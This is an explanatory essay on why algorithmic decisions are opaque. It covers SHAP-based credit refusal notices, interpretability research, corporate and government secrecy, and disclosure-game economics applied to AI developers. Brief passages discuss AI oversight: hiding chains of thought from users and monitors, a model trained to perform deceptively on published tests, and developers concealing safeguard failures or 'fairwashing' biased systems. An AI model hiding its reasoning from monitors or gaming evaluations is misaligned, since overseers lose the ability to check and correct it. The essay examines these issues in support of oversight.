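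Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the purpose of a US refusal notice helps to settle whom the refused applicant should be compared with. The notice has to explain why the lender refused someone it might have approved, and it should help that person qualify. Both aims favour a comparison with someone just above the passing score. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed taking the reasons in these notices from Shapley values in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their procedure allows such a comparison, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

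Even a well-chosen comparison doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 to her risk in combination, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

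Ranking factors by what each would change on its own doesn't solve the problem either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would rank as a cause. Someone has to define "principal reason" before any formula can be used to identify it.

### Tests against the model

An investigator can test an explanation by changing the features it names and running the model again, but different tests can conflict. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income or short tenure, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only her income passes a test of sufficiency, because low income is enough for a refusal. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, because she would still be refused for her short tenure if her income were high. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two common tests can rank the same pair of explanations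 in opposite orders.

Another simple check is to run the explanation software twice. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations needed to calculate exact Shapley values, so when there are many features, software estimates the values from a sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and the applicants the same and repeated the explanation with different samples of 100 past cases. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller data sets, one of them also about credit, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

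These figures come from particular models and a modest sample size. A lender can avoid most of the problem by grouping its features into six factors and using one fixed comparison case, because an exact answer then takes only 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model. Retraining is harder to deal with, because two equally accurate models can rely to very different degrees on features that rise and fall together, such as income and home value. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at once. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves the correlated features tied in the ranking.

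A consistent explanation is still not useful if it gives a false idea of how the model behaves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions could be used to predict what happens when a feature changes. They used five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and drew 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded which direction gave the higher output, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted that direction. In almost all the experiments, SHAP did little better than random guessing. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but not on images.

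They also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that meet two conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline, and the method must treat features separately when a model simply adds their effects. A sufficiently flexible class of models, such as fairly ordinary neural networks, contains a model with any given combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant.

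SHAP compares an applicant with other people and was not built to predict the effect of a small change, so this test can reasonably be called unfair to the mathematics. But people do read SHAP values as showing what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on its survival results.

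Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask even less of an explanation. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about each applicant. Many trees would have refused her. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that her refusal alone did not. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the tree may be of any depth, even when an honest lender calculates them exactly. A tree with enough branches can match her explanation and still treat any finite list of other applicants in any way. Receiving explanations for other people as well doesn't help.

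The result changes if she knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree at most ten questions deep can sort people into at most 1,024 groups, so her SHAP values do restrict how it could treat others. The theorem concerns what she can conclude with certainty, and an explanation that is uninformative in that sense may still be a good hint. An engineer looking for a bug can test a hint by acting on it, but a person deciding whether to appeal has less chance to check.

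*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on artificial and real data, found that no method was best in all conditions, so switching to another method is not a general solution.

### What a refused applicant can do with an attribution

A correct attribution may still give the applicant little to act on. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) observes that methods like SHAP describe why a model rated someone a high risk, but not which changes would be enough for approval. The main reason may be past defaults, which the applicant cannot undo. Another calculation can search for the easiest set of changes that would win approval, leaving fixed whatever the applicant cannot alter.

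*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations that language models wrote for denied requests. It counted an explanation as useful if some change to the features named in the explanation would reverse the decision. When a denial had only one reason, citing a true reason was a good sign that the explanation would be useful. When a denial had several reasons, checking whether explanations were correct could not distinguish the useful ones from the others. For example, if a bank refuses someone because of her debts and her short job tenure, a letter that mentions only the debts is true, but she could pay them off and be refused again.

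The applicant may instead think the decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider an explanation suggesting that she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. She might cite this in an appeal because it looks absurd, but it only shows that the model is wrong about somebody similar to her, not about her. The paper gives better grounds: an error in her data, important evidence that the model ignored, or other equally well-supported models that would have approved her.

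*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge to an output because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind it. This is too strong for Shapley values, which follow exactly from the model's outputs once someone has chosen a baseline for comparison. But Shapley values do not describe the steps inside the model, so an applicant cannot use them to find and dispute a particular step.

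### Models that people can read from the start

Günther and colleagues suspect that only a model that is already simple can have useful explanations of this kind for everyone. If so, the lender might as well show people the model itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for doing so in 2019. She called for an end to post-hoc explanations of black-box models in high-stakes decisions because the explanations can be "misleading and often wrong".

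Rudin argued that an explanation which matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so people could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in theirs. She therefore wanted developers to build readable models from the start, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees or scorecards with a few terms.

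Rudin argues that readable models are largely as accurate as opaque ones when the columns of the data already mean something, such as income or number of arrests. She was replying to the standard objection that readable models are less accurate, an assumption on which DARPA partly based its research programme. Many different models usually fit data with meaningful columns about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is predicting new arrests among defendants in Florida. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

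In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death by adding up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the less readable methods they tried. Because they could read it, they noticed that it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern arose because hospitals had been giving these patients intensive care, which improved their survival. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home. The researchers could correct the curve by hand.

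Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation is evidence against the simplest scorecards, but less so against readable models in general. In the simulation, a short credit history was a good sign in people who used much of their available credit and a bad sign in others. A traditional scorecard gives each length of history one value for everybody. Where credit history mattered appreciably, that value pointed in the right direction in only 28% of cases. But the researchers deliberately built this reversal into the simulation, and a readable model with a term combining credit history and credit use could have represented it.

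The examples in Rudin's favour also have limits. New arrests are hard for anyone to predict, so a complicated model has little room to do better. A bank with millions of loans may earn a great deal from a gain in accuracy that looks negligible in a research paper. For images, speech and ordinary language, nobody has built a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large neural network. For consumer credit, where the data are tables with meaningful columns, it seems reasonable to expect a lender to show that its black box is better before relying on it. Rudin's proposal is much less useful to a government that wants to regulate language models.

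### Reading the network itself

For those models, researchers are trying to read the weights and activations directly, in work called mechanistic interpretability. Labelling neurons one by one looked hopeless at first because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label these features, but each autoencoder reproduces the model's activations imperfectly.

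More recent work has returned to studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's computations can be described as compactly with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and uses the neurons to trace which groups of units are responsible for particular behaviours. This method avoids the errors that sparse autoencoders introduce, since they reproduce a model's activations only approximately.

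Interpretability research is far from complete. In late 2025 the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's interpretability research site, still called it surprising that "nobody really knows" how language models work internally. Neurons are also only one part of a language model, and other parts move information between words or carry it from layer to layer. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, said he expects researchers to need different tools for different parts and considers the neuron layers already fairly tractable.

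A regulator could use this research more easily to find misconduct than to rule it out. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications, and an investigator finds neurons that respond to foreign birthplaces. She could switch them off and see whether the model still refuses the same applicants. If its decisions change, she has strong evidence that birthplace made a difference. If they don't, the model may still be inferring birthplace from an applicant's name or spelling, through neurons she has not examined. Even if she could label 95% of the neurons in a million-neuron network, 50,000 would remain unlabeled.

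Even with a complete set of labels, someone would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined to produce a refusal. Researchers have done this for selected behaviours, but they have no agreed way to establish that such an account leaves nothing important out. A regulator who has to certify that a model never uses a forbidden ground can't yet do so by inspecting its internals.

### Remedies other than disclosure

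If a court ordered the bank to release its network, outside experts could experiment on it, which can be valuable in an audit. The applicant would still not get a reason, because the bank does not have one. A legal duty to explain may even make matters worse if the bank meets it with the output of a single SHAP run and everyone treats that as the reason.

The remedies for this opacity work before disclosure or apart from it. Governments can fund research on network internals, although nobody can say when it will produce an explanation that regulators could rely on. A lender can choose a readable model, which for tables of credit data may be as accurate as an unreadable one, or nearly so. Or an organisation can limit what it allows an unreadable model to decide, much as the French health insurance fund used its computer to flag doctors but not to judge them.

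The work of Freiesleben and colleagues suggests another way to set such a limit. A bank could train several equally accurate models on the same records and compare their answers for each applicant. Where the answers differ, a refusal would depend on an arbitrary choice of model, so a loan officer should decide. This requires more computing and more staff, but nobody has to understand any of the models. A refusal could still be unfair when the answers match, because all the models could have learned the same prejudice from the records.

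## Opacity because someone withholds what is known

An applicant learns no more from a simple scoring formula that the lender keeps secret than from a neural network that nobody understands. The second premise behind inspection fails here because somebody chose to withhold the record of the reasoning. The lender, a court or a legislature could reverse that choice, so it matters how good the reasons for secrecy are.

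### Secret scores and the turn to explanation

*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, is the best-known account of this kind of opacity. It covers credit scoring, internet search and finance, where companies keep detailed records of people's lives while the law protects the methods they use to judge people from those records. Pasquale describes three ways of keeping outsiders ignorant. "Real" secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know something to keep it to themselves, as a non-disclosure agreement does. Obfuscation hides information that has to be released, for instance by burying the important page among thousands of others. Pasquale calls the result "remediable incomprehensibility" because someone could end it, which is truer of a secret scorecard than of a large neural network.

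Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that the demand for "explainability" has displaced an older demand for access and left secrecy intact. Access lets outsiders read the code, data or minutes directly, whereas an explanation is the owner's account of something it keeps closed, and the owner decides what to include. They compare this to the European Central Bank, which resisted requests for its documents and instead offered to explain its decisions clearly. A lender that sends out letters based on SHAP values is in a similar position, since it chooses the comparison case and nobody outside sees the model.

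Their main evidence is the draft of the EU's AI Act. Under the draft, the provider of a high-risk system could meet its transparency duties with instructions for use and statistics about the outputs, without revealing how the system worked. Regulators could demand source code and training data but had to keep them confidential, and people harmed by a system had no way to complain to those regulators. Legislators added a right to complain before adopting the Act in 2024.

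Busuioc and colleagues accept that source code is useless to most applicants, but argue that journalists, academics and regulators can read it and raise the alarm for everyone else. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose learning algorithm for checking childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When families tried to challenge the results, officials said they could not see the algorithm's inputs. An expert with access to the system and its results might have found the pattern, which explanations sent to individual families would probably not have revealed. This is a good argument for access, but experts who obtain a neural network still need explanation methods to study it, though they have no interest in making the system look good.

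### Reasons for secrecy

A company that has spent years developing a model loses much of its advantage if rivals can copy it. Cofone accepts that this concern is often legitimate in competitive markets for consumer products. The concern justifies keeping code, weights and training methods from the public, since rivals could use anything published. It is a much weaker reason to hide how well a system works, because rivals cannot rebuild a model from its error rate.

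The American health insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. In Cofone's account, managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predictions, and a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it started using the tool. According to a lawsuit against the company, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that nine in ten of all the refusals were wrong. But the figures would have given a regulator good grounds to investigate, and UnitedHealth could have released them without releasing any code. It resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents.

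Commercial secrecy can keep information about a system even from the organization that uses it. Busuioc and colleagues quote the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced and referred questions to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues suggest that public bodies refuse to buy high-risk systems unless the vendor gives up its claims to secrecy.

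Owners also argue that people who know the rules will game them. Cofone points out that this can happen only if people can change what the system measures, the change is easy, and it doesn't genuinely improve their standing. Someone who raises her credit score by paying her bills on time for three years has become a better risk. But if a tax authority audited everyone who claimed more than 5,000 dollars in expenses, a cheat could claim 4,900 and avoid the audit. The authority has good reason to keep that threshold from taxpayers, but not from a court or an auditor checking whether it targets a minority.

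How easily people can game a system also depends on how well it is designed. Busuioc and colleagues mention using household water consumption as an indicator of benefits fraud. A cheat who learned of this could leave a tap running. An honest claimant who uses little water can't defend herself if she doesn't know about the rule.

Security is a better reason than gaming to withhold information when disclosure would help someone do serious damage. If a developer published exactly how its model helped a tester plan an attack, every reader would get the same help. Unlike competition and gaming, security can also be a reason against confidential review, since each extra reader adds some risk of an irreversible leak. Governments deal with that risk by using a few inspectors with security clearance. Outsiders find security claims especially hard to assess because they can't judge the danger without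 seeing the secret. Security and competition can also be hard to separate, as when Anthropic redacted evidence from a 2026 assessment by the independent evaluator METR because the evidence could accelerate other developers.

The last reason is other people's privacy. An applicant who wants to check a credit model for bias may ask for the records it was trained on, which contain other borrowers' incomes and defaults. Removing the names is often not enough, because a few facts such as an address, an age and an unusual job can identify someone. The lender should not give the applicant the records or publish them, but it can release approval rates for large groups and let a regulator study the records on the lender's premises.

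Most of these reasons rest on the risk that a rival, a cheat, an attacker or a prying neighbour will misuse the information. A regulator or an expert bound to confidentiality is normally none of these. The expert might leak something or later work for a competitor, but companies take the same risk with their own staff and contractors. So although these are good reasons not to publish the information, they are fairly weak reasons to refuse confidential review, except for the most dangerous security information.

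Busuioc and colleagues worry that regulators bound by confidentiality can't alert parliaments, journalists or each other to what they learn, and that understaffed regulators will look only where companies tell them to. If a regulator reads a lender's code in secret and finds nothing wrong, the public has to trust that it looked carefully and would have reported a problem. Publishing the regulator's conclusions, along with figures on outcomes and errors, would partly solve this while keeping the code secret.

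### How AI companies came to hide their models' reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, included several examples, but OpenAI decided not to show users the raw chains of thought.

OpenAI's first reason for hiding the chain of thought was safety. A chain of thought might let the company "read the mind" of a model and, for example, look for signs that it was manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to write whatever it was thinking, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. It also did not want to show customers unfiltered and possibly "unaligned" text. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as well, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. To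 partly offset these, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer, and it showed users a summary written by a model.

The safety argument supports leaving the chain of thought untrained, but it doesn't require the company to hide it. OpenAI could show users the raw text and not train on their reactions. The best argument for hiding it is that if customers keep posting embarrassing extracts, the company will be tempted to train the model not to write such things, which would also remove evidence that its monitors need. That seems plausible, though it depends on how well the company resists pressure. An outside auditor who reads the text in confidence would create hardly any of that pressure.

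The commercial argument became stronger as developers worried more about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, counts this worry among OpenAI's motives for hiding the chain of thought. A chain of thought is particularly useful for distillation because the working for a mathematics problem gives the student model a method to imitate, while the answer alone teaches it little. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that displays its chain of thought, and described how it had improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1. If so, hiding the raw chain of thought did not prevent distillation, although it may have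 made it harder. In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Distillation is a serious reason not to give every customer the raw text of a model's reasoning, because a rival can sign up and use the text to train a competing model. But an auditor who reads a few thousand chains of thought on the developer's own computers can't use them this way.

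AI companies now differ in how much of a model's reasoning they let customers see. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the main commercial services, covering models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, its newer programming interface keeps the chain of thought on OpenAI's servers, puts it back into the conversation when the model needs it, and removes it from what the developer receives. Goedecke doesn't object to the secrecy itself, but thinks OpenAI, which promoted the interface as faster and easier to use, should have said openly that it was also meant to hide the chain of thought.

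According to Ansari, Google displays the model's thinking in its own console but sends programs that call the model an encrypted signature, which preserves the reasoning between turns. Google's developer documentation says that summaries are also available. Ansari lists raw reasoning among the options for Anthropic's models. That was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but Anthropic's documentation says that the Claude 4 models that followed provide only a summary by default, with the full text available by special arrangement. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 on their own computer can read everything it writes.

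### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. In its chain of thought about one applicant, the model infers from her surname that she may have been born abroad, considers whether she will stay in the country, and then discusses her two defaults. A summary might state that the model considered her credit history and the stability of her circumstances. This is a reasonable summary, but an investigator looking for discrimination would learn nothing from it. The bank also receives only the summary, so it could not tell the applicant about the surname even if it wanted to.

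Omissions like this may not be random. A developer that hides the raw text partly because it may contain objectionable material also has a reason to keep such material out of the summary, though it is what an auditor most needs to see. The auditor can't estimate how often this happens without comparing summaries with the originals. A developer could allow this by giving the auditor, in confidence, both versions of a random sample of cases.

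A summary also prevents some useful tests. With the original text, an auditor can search 10,000 decisions for any mention of nationality. If she can also feed text back to the model, she can delete a step or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes, which is one way to find out whether the written reasoning matters. Ansari notes that even the complete text may not be faithful, but an auditor with only a summary can't easily tell whether the model or the summarizer left something out.

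Ordinary users also can't inspect the hidden reasoning, so a programmer who gets a wrong figure from a model can't look for the step where the calculation went wrong. OpenAI charges customers for the hidden text as part of the output, so they also have to trust its count of words they can't see.

### Redaction and voluntary disclosure

Some laws allow companies to withhold information from documents they must publish. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe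 the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These conditions improve on silent omission because a reader can see that something is missing and a prosecutor could later ask for it. Their weakness is that the developer initially decides what is necessary, and the law provides no routine check of those decisions. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state in confidence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that these reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

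Most of what the public knows about AI companies comes from what the companies choose to release. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored major developers out of 100 on whether they disclose things like their training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use their models.

| Edition | Average score | Where the information came from |
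|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | The researchers' search of public information on 10 companies |
| May 2024 | 58 | Reports submitted by 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 41 | Reports from 7 companies and the researchers' search for 6 others |

The averages exaggerate the changes. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information in response. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the questions, made several stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored poorly or fairly poorly.

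Some companies became more secretive between 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest. According to Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the index, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

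IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and may gain more from openness than a developer competing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little incentive to go further. The index measures only what companies make public, so a company could score badly while showing regulators everything, or score well while concealing a crucial test result.

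### Secret rules for testing AI

Governments can also conceal how they assess AI. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on the models it reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause would last while the administration carried out an executive order of 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release.

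The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and then decided not to publish it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order itself classified the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The security argument is reasonable there, because a published test could help attackers or let a developer train its model to perform deceptively on it. The argument is weaker for the rest of the framework, such as the rules on who takes part and how, and secrecy about those may even undermine the testing. In *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026), companies said that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer their models for review because they knew too little about it.

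The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The Information reported in November that the administration had refused to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that the government found and withheld in full. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

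The government withheld the framework partly on grounds of national security. It withheld the names of the trusted partners partly as confidential commercial information, because they came from companies' customer lists. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but The Next Web had reported in August that the framework was not classified. Either that report was mistaken or the government classified the framework later.

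Secrecy about the government's legal authority for the framework is harder to justify. The only record the government identified on this question was a draft executive order, which it withheld as privileged advice and internal deliberation. Lawyers need to advise officials in private, but the government could name the statute it relies on without releasing that advice. Naming the statute wouldn't help anyone attack a computer system or copy a model, and people can't easily argue that the government has exceeded its powers without knowing which statute it relies on.

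A regulator can inspect a company's secrets in confidence, but here the government is withholding the material, so someone outside the executive branch has to inspect it. The Freedom of Information Act allows a judge to read withheld records in private and order the release of any part that the exemptions don't cover. Bot Mutiny reports finding no ruling on the government's claims as of 6 November.

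## Telling ignorance from concealment

Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant, and both tell her that their models are too complex to determine whether her birthplace affected the result. One bank has never checked. The other tested its model last year, found that foreign-born applicants got worse scores for no good reason, and filed the report away.

She has good reasons to want to know which bank is which. A bank that hides a known fault deserves more blame than a careless one. An order to produce documents would get the report from the bank that has it, but nothing from the other, which needs to run a test or use a simpler model. Silence is also stronger evidence when it comes from someone who must know the answer than from someone who may not.

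A bank that has no report and a bank that is hiding one would send the same letter saying that they have none. A bank can prove that it has a report by producing it, but it can hardly prove that it doesn't have one. Even the employee who wrote the letter may not know whether the bank has a report, because another department may hold it.

Governments face the same difficulty with AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the science from what it calls information asymmetries. Even if scientists closed the gaps, developers would still know things that outsiders don't, such as what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal tests.

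### A working test

An outsider can ask two questions about anything she wants to know:

- Could anyone who now holds the information answer?
- Would more access make the system clearer to a competent inspector?

For the bank with the report, both answers are yes, so the opacity comes from concealment. Both are no if she asks why a large network with published weights produced a particular score, because everyone already has access and nobody can explain the score.

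Mixed answers are useful too. An engineer may remember why her team dropped a variable from the model, though no file records it. An inspector should then interview the engineer, because further access to the system would not reveal the reason. If nobody at the bank has compared refusal rates by birthplace but its records would allow it, the inspector should get the records and make the comparison herself.

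The test works only on specific questions. Cofone recommends answering "we can't tell you" with "why not?" and asking what the particular disclosure would compromise. Cofone also considers it a red flag when a company has no performance data.

The outsider usually has to guess whether any insider knows the answer. Economists have worked out what she can infer from the insiders' silence, both when she is sure they know and when she isn't.

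### Silence from someone who knows

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

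In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith illustrates this process, which economists call unravelling, with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will take the rest to average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing too. That leaves a silent group averaging 2.45, so more students reveal their grades, and this continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by doing so.

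Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and treats anything withheld as unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom admits that this takes an extreme view of what a buyer can verify, since it includes the statement "I have reported everything I know," which an applicant can't verify when a bank makes it.

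### Silence from someone who may not know

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, the manager may have no information but cannot prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that buyers should then not assume the worst about a silent seller, who may have nothing to disclose. Sellers with bad enough news take advantage of this and stay silent too.

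The model gives an exact figure for how many do so. Suppose the quality of a company's safeguards is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company knows it with probability p. The company can disclose the truth at no cost, cannot lie, and wants the public to think as well of it as possible. A company that knows its quality will disclose it if it is above some cutoff t and stay silent if it is below.

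The silent companies are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all companies know nothing, and their quality averages ½. A share p × t know and are hiding it, and their quality averages t/2. The public's estimate for a silent company is the average over both groups. A company exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

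Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) × (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a company knows (p) | Cutoff (t) | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |

When p is 0.36, silence is fairly good evidence of ignorance, since four in five silent companies don't know. When p is 0.96, four in five are hiding something. The cutoff falls to zero as p approaches 1, which is Grossman's result, but it falls slowly. Even at 0.96, one informed company in six can still conceal what it knows by staying silent.

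Spreading knowledge can also increase concealment up to a point. The share of all companies that hide bad results rises from 16% to 25% as p goes from 0.36 to 0.75, then returns to 16% at 0.96. In the middle of the range, many companies know they have bad results, and there are still plenty of ignorant companies for them to hide among.

According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in a family of models where outsiders don't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. In one of these models, the sender has many results and can reveal any selection of them. A developer that publishes four reassuring safety tests is in that position, because outsiders don't know whether it ran four tests or forty.

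### "Nobody understands these systems"

Economists built these models for sellers and company managers, so what follows applies their theory to AI rather than reporting a finding about it. Developers often know how well their safeguards held up when testers tried to defeat them, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose results that point to inadequate safeguards.

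Suppose 96% of developers have such results, but the public believes only 36% do because it has so often heard that nobody understands AI. It will then rate a silent developer's safeguards at 0.44, instead of the 0.17 it would give if it knew the true figure. Any developer whose safeguards fall below 0.44 can therefore safely say nothing. About 91% of silent developers will be hiding poor results, though the public believes only 20% are. The silent developers' safeguards will average about 0.25, little more than half the public's rating.

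The claim that "nobody understands these systems" is largely true of why a network produced a particular output, but anyone with the test results can count how often a safeguard failed in testing. People who know a great deal can therefore use the claim to avoid disclosing it, so an outsider should estimate p separately for each thing she asks about.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Disclosure usually has a cost. If every company is known to be informed but disclosing costs an amount c, the cutoff in the example above becomes 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of companies silent. Smith suggests looking to costs to explain silence when managers clearly have the information, as when they redact contracts they must file. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) fit ignorance and cost into one theory by treating an ignorant company as one whose disclosure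 cost is infinite. They also show that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure. An outsider who has ruled out ignorance must still consider whether a real trade secret or some other cost explains the silence.

The theory also assumes that the audience is suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and few loan applicants get any feedback about what a bank withheld.

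Even a suspicious applicant may have no way to penalize a company for staying silent. Investors can pay less for a silent company's shares, but a refused applicant has nothing to withdraw. Unravelling requires an audience whose opinion matters to the company, such as its large customers, a regulator or a court that may hold silence against it.

The theory is too pessimistic in one respect. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. A developer that expects to be in business for decades may do the same.

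### Explanations made to look innocent

The theory also requires that outsiders can check what a company discloses. They can check a count of refused applicants against the records, but an explanation produced after the decision is much harder to check. The bank with the damning report may therefore do better to send a harmless-looking explanation than to stay silent. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when it makes a biased system look fair.

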